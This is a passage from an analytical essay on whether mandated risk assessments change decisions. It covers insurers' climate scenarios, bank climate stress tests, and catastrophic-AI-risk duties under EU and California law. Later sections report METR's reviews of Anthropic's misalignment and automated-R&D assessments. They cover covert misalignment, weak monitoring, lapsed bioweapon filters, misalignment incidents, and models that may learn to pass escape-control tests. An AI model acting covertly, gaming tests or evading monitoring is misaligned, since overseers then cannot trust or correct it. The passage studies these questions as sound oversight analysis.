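EIOPA found that insurers' climate analysis had become deeper and that many now calculated losses instead of only describing them, though it was reporting on the success of its own policy. It also found that insurers in countries with comparable exposures reached different conclusions about whether climate risk was material, and it didn't think their risk profiles fully explained this. Insurers may be using different thresholds, methods or "levels of ambition". If so, an insurer's answer depends partly on what its national supervisor will accept. Poor data could also explain some of the differences.

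The actuarial consultancy Milliman surveyed 33 European life insurers in May and June 2025. More than half had built climate risk into their main risk categories, though a third had left it out of at least one process. Their scenarios varied widely, with interest rate changes ranging from zero to more than 2.75 percentage points. Many relied heavily on the NGFS, and Milliman couldn't tell how they dealt with known gaps such as tipping points.

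Most of the life insurers considered climate in their investments, but only 30% to 50% did so in areas such as capital, liabilities and operations. Milliman warns that firms interested in sustainability were more likely to respond and that people tend to overstate their efforts, so the true shares are probably lower. Even with a random sample of 33, a result of 40% would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way. An investment team may also consider climate without changing which bonds it buys.

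EIOPA reported that a growing number of insurers linked their climate analysis to defined management actions, and that more were taking the findings into account in strategy. It gave no numbers, and it added that use in strategy and capital planning was "still limited in some parts of the market". A defined management action is also only a plan, such as a statement that the insurer would raise premiums.

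The unevenness British supervisors found was mostly in the quality of firms' work. The European Central Bank gave examples of banks with buffers against nature-related losses, which show that some firms act, but it chose them to illustrate good practice. None of these findings shows how many reinsurance contracts, premiums or investments an insurer changed because of a climate scenario.

### What banks did with their loans

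The evidence on banks' decisions is better, because researchers can compare the loans of banks that took part in a climate stress test with those of banks that didn't.

Bischof, Giese and colleagues (2025), in *Transparency and Real Effects of Climate Stress Tests for Banks*, studied the 230 largest listed European banks from 2017 to 2022, of which 55 went through a climate stress test. They scored each bank's climate disclosures on 35 items. The tested banks added about 12 items on average, roughly twice as many as the other banks. But across more than 66,000 companies that borrowed from these banks, they found no average effect on lending.

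If the ritual objection is right, tested banks should disclose more without changing their lending. But the averages hide a split among these banks. About half of them accounted for all of the extra disclosure, and they tended to have an earlier commitment to climate issues, pressure from investors or larger exposures. Their high-emitting borrowers received less long-term credit and grew more slowly. The other tested banks moved towards longer loans.

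So the tests may have prompted banks that already had reasons to act, or those banks may have acted anyway. Bischof and colleagues sorted the tested banks by how much their disclosure grew around the time of the tests, and some other pressure could have caused both the increase in disclosure and the change in lending.

An average effect near zero can also hide changes that cancel out. De Bandt, Nefzi and Werner (2026), in *Stress Testing European Banks' Transition Risk and Lending Behavior*, examined more than two million new loans around the European Central Bank's 2021–22 test. On average, the link between a borrower's carbon intensity and its interest rate barely changed. But the tested banks moved new credit away from their more carbon-intensive existing customers. They also charged new customers about 0.1 percentage points more, or €1,000 a year on a €1 million loan, for each standard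 deviation of extra carbon intensity.

de Bandt and colleagues also found that banks in the most demanding part of the test, where they had to do the modelling themselves, didn't respond noticeably more than banks in the lighter parts. They think the test worked by giving banks information and subjecting them to scrutiny. If that is right, supervisors could perhaps get the same effect with much less paperwork.

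Two other studies found changes in lending, but in different directions. *Bank lending implications of climate stress tests* (Gschossmann, Kok and De Cicco) found that banks in the European Central Bank's 2022 test cut credit to high-emitting industries relative to other banks, even though the test had no consequences for capital and the results were not public. Only the banks that performed best in the test made these cuts. *Climate stress tests, bank lending, and the transition to the carbon-neutral economy* (Fuchs, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found that banks in the 2020 French pilot lent more to high emitters, but at higher interest rates. These banks also gathered new information about climate risk and lent more for green purposes.

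These results needn't conflict, because a bank that finds a loan riskier than it thought can reasonably either lend less or charge more. They would look contradictory if the purpose of a test were to deny polluters credit, but that isn't a prudential supervisor's job. Either response is a changed decision, which is evidence against the strongest version of the ritual objection, in which nothing ever changes. However, the studies cover banks, and mostly transition risk, so they don't show whether an insurer changes its flood cover.

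### Learning, proportionality and challenge

Supervisors reply that firms need several rounds to learn. EIOPA said in 2021 that it expected methods to develop with experience, and AMICE agreed. But Power's theory also predicts steady refinement, because people who keep records tend to keep more of them. Better methods therefore can't show which side is right. An insurer that started in 2021 could have completed about four annual ORSAs by the end of 2024, and most reinsurance contracts come up for renewal every year, so it had time to act on any gap it found. Supervisors who rely on the learning argument should say how many more rounds they would allow before conceding that the exercise doesn't work.

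They have also tried to reduce the burden. EU law will exempt small and non-complex insurers from long-term scenarios, and the PRA similarly expects less of firms that are less exposed. EIOPA's *Managing climate risk while balancing calls for regulatory simplification* (2025) supports simpler rules as long as they don't weaken financial stability or consumer protection, and describes an app that makes an open-source catastrophe model easier to use.

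An insurer's size is a poor guide to its climate exposure, though. A small mutual that insures one river valley may need the analysis more than a large motor insurer. AMICE suggested a better criterion, relief for insurers without significant climate risk, but an insurer has to assess its exposure before it can say it qualifies. A simple reverse stress test, like Harbour's, would often be enough.

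The most promising reply is that supervisors can challenge what firms send them. The finding that scrutiny mattered more than the amount of modelling supports this, and EIOPA wants national supervisors to follow up the unexplained differences between insurers. But Power would expect some kinds of challenge to make matters worse. If a supervisor criticises every insurer that reports a large loss, insurers will report smaller losses and add longer caveats the next year, and their reports will become as uninformative as university references. He recommends letting people admit problems without being blamed. Since the banks studied by Gschossmann and colleagues cut lending without any threat to their capital, supervisors may not need to punish firms to get a response.

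### A study that could tell ritual from use

Because the EU exempts small insurers from the new duty, researchers could compare insurers just above and just below the exemption limit, before and after the duty begins in January 2027. Firms of nearly the same size should otherwise behave alike, so a difference that emerged between the two groups would probably come from the requirement.

Supervisors could run an experiment to test more directly whether their challenge changes firms' decisions. They might take 200 insurers, including small ones, and hold an extra meeting with the boards of a randomly chosen half about which decisions the climate analysis had informed. Before the meetings, all 200 insurers would quote premiums for the same 50 invented houses and report their reinsurance limits. Their directors would say how confident they were that the firm could survive a specified flood. Everyone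 would answer again a year later.

| Measurement | Result if the exercise is a ritual | Result if insurers use it |
|---|---|---|
| The ORSA document | Gets longer, mainly after a supervisor's questions | May get longer or shorter |
| Reinsurance and premiums | Change no more at insurers that found a gap than at the rest | Change mostly at insurers that found a gap |
| Directors' confidence | Rises whatever the analysis found | Falls at insurers that found a gap, until they close it |

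The researchers should measure confidence because false reassurance is the more dangerous part of the ritual objection, and neither the surveys nor the lending studies tested for it. They should also analyze new and existing customers separately, since the bank study that did so found changes that were not visible in the average.

A study of this size would detect only fairly large effects. Suppose 15% of insurers raise their reinsurance limits in an ordinary year. With 100 insurers in each group, the researchers would have about a 70% chance of detecting a rise to 30%, but only about a 15% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. Supervisors in several countries would have to run the experiment together to find an effect that small.

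## Whether the objection to the numbers holds for catastrophic AI risk

Developers of the most advanced AI models now have duties that resemble an insurer's ORSA. They must work out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, assess how serious the danger is, and report to a public authority. A catastrophe here means mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale, for instance from a virus that an AI system helped someone engineer. An insurer can start from decades of flood claims, but an AI developer has almost nothing comparable, so the false-precision objection would seem to be much stronger here. How much the objection matters depends first on whether the law requires developers to give a figure.

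### What developers must estimate

In the EU, the duties come from the AI Act. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models (which can do many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots) apply to the few advanced enough to pose a "systemic risk". Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text of the code's safety chapter and a statement from the chairs who led the drafting. The chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

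A developer that signs the code has to consider at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and large-scale manipulation of people. For each one, it writes scenarios, traces the steps that could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", or a pair such as "unlikely" and "high" impact, instead of a number. The code's only quantitative example uses ranges, one for the percentage chance and one for the damage in euros.

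Other parts of the code are more demanding. Developers must define measurable tiers of dangerous capability, including at least one that their model hasn't reached. They must also estimate when a future model will exceed the highest tier their models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates, but they have to explain their assumptions.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has enforced the EU's rules for these models since 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks after enforcement began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's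 first requests for information*).

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It sets thresholds for how severe the incident must be but not for how likely.

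Californian law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), it sets no standard a model must meet before release. That could change, since *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in November.

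| Duty | Does the developer have to give a number? |
|---|---|
| EU code: risk scenarios and pathways to harm | No |
| EU code: probability and severity of harm | No, words are enough |
| EU code: capability tiers | The tiers must be measurable, so usually a test result |
| EU code: date of reaching the next tier | Yes, but a range of dates will do |
| California: capability thresholds | No, the developer chooses the form |
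| California: summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | No |

So neither set of rules forces a developer to state the chance of a catastrophe. SB 53 may discourage false precision, because it prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that published "a 0.37% chance" without evidence for that precision might find that figure harder to defend than "low, but we are very unsure". Vagueness is probably the greater danger under these rules, because if a developer rates a risk "moderate", hardly anything that happens afterwards could show that the rating was wrong.

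### How to build a quantitative risk model

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, want developers to use numbers for this reason. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue that anyone can check a predicted tenfold rise in damage against events, which isn't possible for a "significant" rise. They estimate risk by multiplying:

$$R = N \times A \times P \times H$$

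Here $N$ is the number of groups that attempt a certain kind of attack, $A$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $H$ is the damage from a success. $R$ is then the expected damage per year.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion report on cyberattacks, applies the method to nine scenarios. In one, criminals break into a small company's network and demand a ransom. The criminals have to complete several steps, such as getting in and then spreading through the network, so $P$ is itself a product. The researchers estimate the chance of completing each step given that the previous one succeeded, and multiply the results.

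They first estimate every factor for a world without AI, using records of past attacks and the advice of security specialists. Then they estimate how AI would change each factor. There is very little data on this, so they rely on expert judgement tied to benchmarks, which are standard tests of what an AI model can do. An expert might consider a model that can solve a certain hacking exercise but nothing harder, and estimate how many groups would attempt the attack. The ransom scenario alone needed 50 such estimates from each expert. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and a level of confidence in that range.

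Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. For the other eight scenarios, they used a language model to simulate the experts. They then drew thousands of random values from the estimates by computer to produce a range for the total. Each draw used the same expert's estimates for all the factors, which is a sensible precaution because someone who overestimates one factor may well overestimate the others.

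One study found that the best AI available in October 2025 raised expected damage in seven of nine scenarios. In the ransom scenario, the only one that both human and simulated experts assessed, the human experts expected a much larger rise, which could be more than ten times as large.

Expected damage fell in two scenarios. The simulated experts' answers suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline without AI, which removed the rare, very expensive outcomes and so lowered the average. In climate scenarios, a range that is too narrow mostly makes a figure look more certain than it is, but in a model like this one it can also make the figure too low.

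Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and recommend them only for comparisons, such as ranking which defences to strengthen first. They left out how defenders would respond to the attacks. Their method also has trouble with new kinds of attack. If no amateur group attacks uranium plants today, the baseline is zero, and any multiple of it is also zero.

### Multiplying five guesses

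Consider an invented case in which an analyst wants the expected yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks on power grids. The analyst thinks that 100 groups would try, twice a year each, and that one attempt in 1,000 would succeed without AI. AI doubles the chance of success, and a successful attack costs $500 million. For simplicity, AI affects only the success rate. In millions of dollars, the expected damage is:

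$$100 \times 2 \times 0.001 \times 2 \times 500 = 200$$

Suppose that the analyst is 90% sure of each factor only to within ten times either way, and that the errors are independent and lognormal. They partly cancel, as they did for the homes in river valleys, but the combined error is far larger than the factor of four there:

$$10^{\sqrt{5}} \approx 172$$

The 90% range therefore runs from about $1.2 million to $34 billion a year. If the analyst's five errors were fully correlated, the range would run from $2,000 to $20 trillion, which is too wide to be informative.

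A factor of ten is probably too pessimistic for some inputs, such as the number of active ransomware gangs. If the analyst knew all five inputs to within a factor of three, the combined error would be a factor of about 12 in either direction. That would be much better, but the range would still run from $17 million to $2.3 billion.

The average is an even bigger problem than the range. With tenfold errors, the median estimate is $200 million but the average is about $27 billion, because a few extremely costly possibilities dominate it. The true figure has only about a 6% chance of exceeding this average. Two advisers could report $200 million and $27 billion from the same inputs without either making an arithmetic mistake. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates similarly warns that in multi-step estimates of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, "means are misleading" when the inputs are uncertain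 by orders of magnitude. Bates's own best estimate of that risk was 1.6%.

### The case against probabilities of extinction

The objection is strongest against estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities*, argue that such estimates are far too unreliable to guide governments. Part of their reasoning is that a democratic government must justify restrictions on what people may do, and an expert's hunch doesn't justify them. They also think there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for this risk.

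A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past events, as car insurers do. Insurers' estimates may differ by perhaps 20% depending on which drivers they compare, a difference they can tolerate. For extinction by AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with extinct animals and with the industrial revolution. Neither comparison shows whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

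A forecaster can also rely on theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often a huge one occurs. Nobody has a theory of that quality for technological progress or politics.

This leaves the forecaster's track record, but a good record on elections or wars can't show that someone is reliable about tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Because such rare events make up so few of the forecasts, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably who was better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

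AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, disagreed about the risk in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds.

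The 3% figure is a clearer case of false precision than anything in the NGFS scenarios, because it summarises people's impressions. The 14.8% loss of output came from data and an equation, although *Nature*'s retraction later undermined it. Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that the AI risk estimates are biased upwards, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it, but they offer less evidence for this.

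Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is narrower than it may seem, though. Neither the EU nor California asks for a probability of extinction. A $1 billion cyberattack is much less exotic than extinction, since Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Narayanan and Kapoor also support policies that would be useful even if the risk turned out to be negligible. A duty to write scenarios and test models could well qualify, but a ban on training new models wouldn't.

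### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who call a risk "negligible" are also making an estimate, but a less clear one. Hickman works for Metaculus, a forecasting website, and gives its record on Ukraine as an example. The site's users put the chance of a Russian invasion by the end of 2022 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing articles that dismissed the idea. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example supports forecasting, but it is an easier case than catastrophic AI risk, because countries have invaded one another many times and the answer came within weeks.

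Another of Hickman's examples is more useful, partly by accident. Someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a certain AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, but would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the total the person started with. Hickman calls the change tenfold when it is a thousandfold, so the inconsistency is probably a slip. But a reader can find it only because the example uses numbers, and nobody would have noticed a contradiction if the person had gone from "extremely unlikely" to "very unlikely".

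In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objects that the uncertainty also applies to the case against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They do place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, which is a reasonable rule for deciding about a ban. However, that rule doesn't resolve Englander's objection, because it isn't evidence that a restriction would increase the risk.

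In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that a single probability is the wrong tool, but wants to replace it with other numbers. Lohn gives the example of a die with three hidden sides and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. Going by the visible sides, a reasonable person might put the probability of rolling a star at one in three. The evidence guarantees only a one-in-six chance, which Lohn calls the belief. Up to four sides could have stars, so the plausibility is four in six. The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance.

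Experts can give the same probability with very different amounts of evidence. An expert who says 25% may have solid evidence on both sides, or almost none, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. A minister would want to know which. Lohn's method doesn't reduce the expert's ignorance, and probably no expert could defend the decimal place in "99.7%". Still, asking experts how strong their evidence is, for and against, takes little effort and would make a bare 25% harder to misread.

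### What an experiment can measure

The objection to the numbers is weaker for AI in one respect, mainly because researchers can run experiments called uplift studies. They give an AI model to one group of people, withhold it from another and compare how well the two groups do at a dangerous task, or at a safe stand-in for one. Researchers can't run an experiment to see how 3 °C of warming would affect national output.

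*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial provides direct evidence on a step for which most risk models rely on a guess.

The finding of "no significant difference" is less reassuring than it sounds, because the trial was small for this purpose. Suppose that 10% of novices would finish the tasks without AI and 20% with it. A trial with about 76 people in each group would have only about a 40% chance of detecting this doubling, but nearly a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30%. The finding is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but not against one that would double the number of people able to do the work.

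Measuring one step more accurately also does little to reduce the error in the total. If the analyst in the power-grid example learned exactly how much AI helps, the combined error would fall only from about 170-fold to 100-fold, because the other four factors would be as uncertain as before.

However, a developer often needs to know only how much its own model adds to the danger. If the model changes only the success rate, dividing the damage with the model by the damage without it cancels out the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage per success. This leaves the ratio of the success rates, which an uplift study measures. The laws address a similar question. SB 53 covers harm to which a model "materially" contributes, and the EU code covers models that significantly lower the barriers to making a weapon.

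Uplift studies have two other limits. Murray and colleagues point out that researchers can't run a realistic trial of elite state hackers attacking espionage targets. Researchers can also test only existing models. The models in the trial by Hong and colleagues, which appeared in February 2026, were about 18 months old by the end of that year. A finding that AI doesn't help is out of date as soon as a clearly better model appears. Evidence that it does help should last longer because new models are seldom less capable, although developers can add safeguards.

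### Forecasts that came in too low

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of nearer events, such as an AI model's score on a test, because people can check them. Such forecasts are closer to the weather-like tasks for which Thompson and Smith think there can be good reason to trust a forecasting model.

The 2022 tournament included such questions, and its forecasters underestimated AI progress in mathematics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

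This was bias, not false precision, so rounding the odds wouldn't have helped.

Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if anyone's forecasts deserve weight, it is the superforecasters' rather than the AI experts'. The Olympiad odds count slightly against this because the experts came closer, but one contest is limited evidence. The odds also don't show that estimates of extinction risk are too low, since by Narayanan and Kapoor's own reasoning, skill at predicting progress in mathematics may not carry over to predicting rare catastrophes.

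The underestimate matters more for the EU duty to estimate when a model will reach the next tier of danger. Under the code, developers should leave a safety margin that reflects, among other things, how accurate similar past assessments have been. A developer that expects to reach a tier in 18 months should therefore have its safeguards ready well before then.

### Climate and AI compared

| Part of the objection | Climate scenarios | Catastrophic AI risk | For AI, the objection is |
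|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Physics as far as temperature, then a curve fitted to past data | None that covers inventions and human intentions | Stronger |
| Past losses | Decades of flood and storm claims | Many ordinary cyberattacks but very few catastrophes | Stronger |
| Pace of change | An estimate may stay usable for years | A new model can make a test out of date within months | Stronger |
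| Checking a step | Nobody can test the damage at 3 °C | Researchers can test what existing models add | Weaker |
| Misuse of the figure | Readers forget the caveats | Readers forget the caveats | Unchanged |

Climate scenarios also have the advantage of a clear baseline. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that economists can describe a world in which nobody acts to cut emissions and measure a policy's effect against it. AI has no comparable baseline because companies try to make their models controllable anyway in order to sell them, so an estimate of the risk "without safety measures" describes a world that no company is building.

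Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of misused figures as good as any from climate finance. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist if their estimate were about a thousandth of that. When a number is this loosely tied to evidence, one person can find it reassuring while another treats it as an emergency.

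### What a developer can usefully report

An estimate of the total damage from a catastrophe is defensible only if it is a range spanning orders of magnitude. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that uses such ranges. Analysts choose from broad bands of likelihood and severity, so they never have to decide between 3% and 4%. A band may still be wrong, but its width shows readers that the estimate is uncertain.

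A threshold can work well even when the estimate is poor, if it lies outside the estimate's range. In the power-grid example, the chance that expected damage exceeds $1 trillion a year is about 0.3%, so an analyst could say with some confidence that it doesn't. The chance that it exceeds $1 billion is about 30%, so a rule that depended on whether it did would be close to useless.

Capability thresholds avoid much of the difficulty because they depend on a test result rather than the whole chain of factors. A developer might add safeguards if its model at least doubles novices' success at a laboratory task. But Murray and colleagues object that such rules never measure risk, so nobody knows whether the safeguards are sufficient. The developer also has to decide what to do when the test result is unclear. Suppose that 10% of unaided novices and 14% of aided ones finish the task, with 76 people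 in each group. The 95% range for the difference runs from about 6 points worse to 14 points better, which includes a doubling. A cautious developer would treat the threshold as crossed unless the whole range is below it. This rule also gives developers a reason to run larger trials.

A ratio can be more reliable than either of the amounts it compares. If a safeguard stops nine out of ten attempts, and the attackers don't find a way around it, it cuts the expected damage by 90%, whether that damage was $1 million or $30 billion.

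A written scenario is probably the best a developer can do for attacks that nobody has tried. It can show which step an attacker would find hardest and whether the AI model makes that step easier, without claiming how likely the attack is. But readers tend to find a detailed scenario more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely to come true. A developer could guard against this by stating how strong the evidence is for each step and which result in the next round of tests would change the scenario.

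## Whether the ritual and mandate objections hold for AI

The ritual objection is easier to examine for AI than the others, because one developer has published its risk assessments and let outsiders review them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued risk reports in February and August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed parts of both. If Power is right that people produce records mainly to protect themselves from blame, the reports should become longer and more careful while Anthropic's decisions stay the same.

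### What METR found

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, was low as of July. It supported this with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that severe hidden misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely.

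METR published its review on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

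This kind of reassurance doesn't last long, because the next model will probably be more capable. The review appeared more than three months after the July date the assessment covered. By then Anthropic had published documentation for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, so the review came too late to affect the decisions it was about.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Even so, examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who had read only the public report would have been too confident in that monitoring. False reassurance, the more dangerous of the two problems raised in the ritual objection, can happen without anyone intending it.

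A second review, from November, dealt with the risk that AI speeds up AI research beyond people's ability to oversee it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but they thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

The public and private versions differed here too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been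 more informative than "less than two".

METR separately estimated a related quantity, how fast Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks. Most of the team put it at about twice the earlier pace, but 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. With a range that wide, a developer can defend an answer above or below two, and will be tempted to choose the one that requires it to do nothing.

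### Whether an assessment has changed a decision

The reviews have changed documents. In the spring, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text afterwards. Power would expect a ritual to change documents too, so such changes don't show that the reviews are more than a ritual.

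Evidence about decisions comes mostly from the developer. In October Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinise AI companies, published a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought conflicted with its statements about safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly steps the company had taken for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei's list includes delaying the Mythos model and adding very strong biological safeguards to the company's models. He attributes the safeguards to "concerning results in bio uplift trials".

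If that account is right, an experiment measured a danger and the company changed its product at some cost to itself. No one has documented a climate scenario having that much effect on an insurer. The delay of Mythos is harder to assess because it is unclear what Anthropic would otherwise have done. Mowshowitz accepts that the steps on the list were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

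Anthropic also didn't apply the biological safeguards everywhere. According to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report disclosed that the company's bioweapon filters had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. A supervisor could read this as a failure of control or as candour, and both readings seem fair. A firm that wanted the report only to deflect criticism would probably have left the lapse out.

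Actual incidents have also changed decisions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training after a wave of misalignment incidents. This is a sensible reaction, like an insurer raising its premiums after a flood, but a forward-looking assessment is supposed to prompt action before the harm occurs.

One item on Calvin's list bears on the ritual objection. The third version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, its internal rules on dangerous capabilities, dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility, and he has a point, since a test can become obsolete within months. But the change also removed a consequence of bad results that outsiders knew in advance. Almost any decision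 is now compatible with almost any result, so outsiders can't tell whether the assessment affected what the company did.

Researchers used statistics to settle this question for banks' lending, but they can't do the same here because only a handful of companies build such models. A developer could write down, before testing, which results would delay a release and for how long, and leave a copy with an outside evaluator. The record would also show whether the developer changed a threshold before or after seeing the result. Anthropic changed two of its thresholds between the February and August reports, for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Those changes may have been improvements, but a dated copy would let others check whether they were made before the results were known.

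### Who pays if the assessment is wrong

Harbour Mutual, the invented insurer, has a financial reason to get its flood estimate right, because it would pay more than half the claims in its bad year for 2050. An AI developer, however, assesses harm that would fall mostly on people who have no contract with it.

A hypothetical AI developer worth $100 billion can earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model three months early. There is a 1% chance that the early model causes a catastrophe costing $500 billion, which another three months of work on safeguards would prevent. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the company ought to wait. But it can't lose more than it is worth. Even if the courts took everything it had, its expected loss would be 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so its shareholders would be better off with the early release.

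An insurer's failure can also hurt others. If floods exhausted Harbour's capital, policyholders would go unpaid, but Harbour's owners would lose all £180 million first. In the AI example, $400 billion of the damage falls on strangers even after the developer is bankrupt.

This affects what a developer writes down. A frank report may help rivals, alarm customers or invite regulation, while most of the benefit goes to other people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and it is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, but readers then have to take METR's word for its conclusions.

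*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that reputation can supply some of the missing incentive. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers and rivals then copy them. As evidence, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies often become more interested in it. This could work for practices that outsiders can see, but it gives a company less reason to be careful about things that only its own staff will ever know.

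Outside testing therefore matters more for AI than for Harbour's floods, and it currently depends heavily on the developer's consent. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review, although it made no redactions. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could also edit the summary of METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 before release. For those tests, METR had ten business days of access to the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic. The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. That review may catch errors, but it can't count as an independent check.

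In September Amodei proposed putting evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and compared them with the supervisors who work inside some banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR shares a building with some AI company staff, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. The last objection seems the most serious, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But better access has already made a difference. METR's November finding about the early warning threshold came from an investigation that included interviews and private data and went much deeper than its October review.

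Even an independent auditor would need something definite to check, and Cotra points out that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly verify or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, since training may simply teach it to do well on the tests. She therefore wants more researchers to have access to the underlying evidence so that they can develop standards.

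### An old power and a new purpose

Legislators in the EU and California have passed laws that directly address catastrophic AI risk, so the mandate objection has little force there. A critic can still call the duties in those laws useless or expensive, but can't fairly say that the officials who enforce them gave themselves the task.

The US government has no such statute. An executive order in June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" for developers to share their most advanced models with the government before release. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that the administration couldn't lawfully have made sharing compulsory without a statute authorizing it. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto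 AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the outcome a licensing system in practice.

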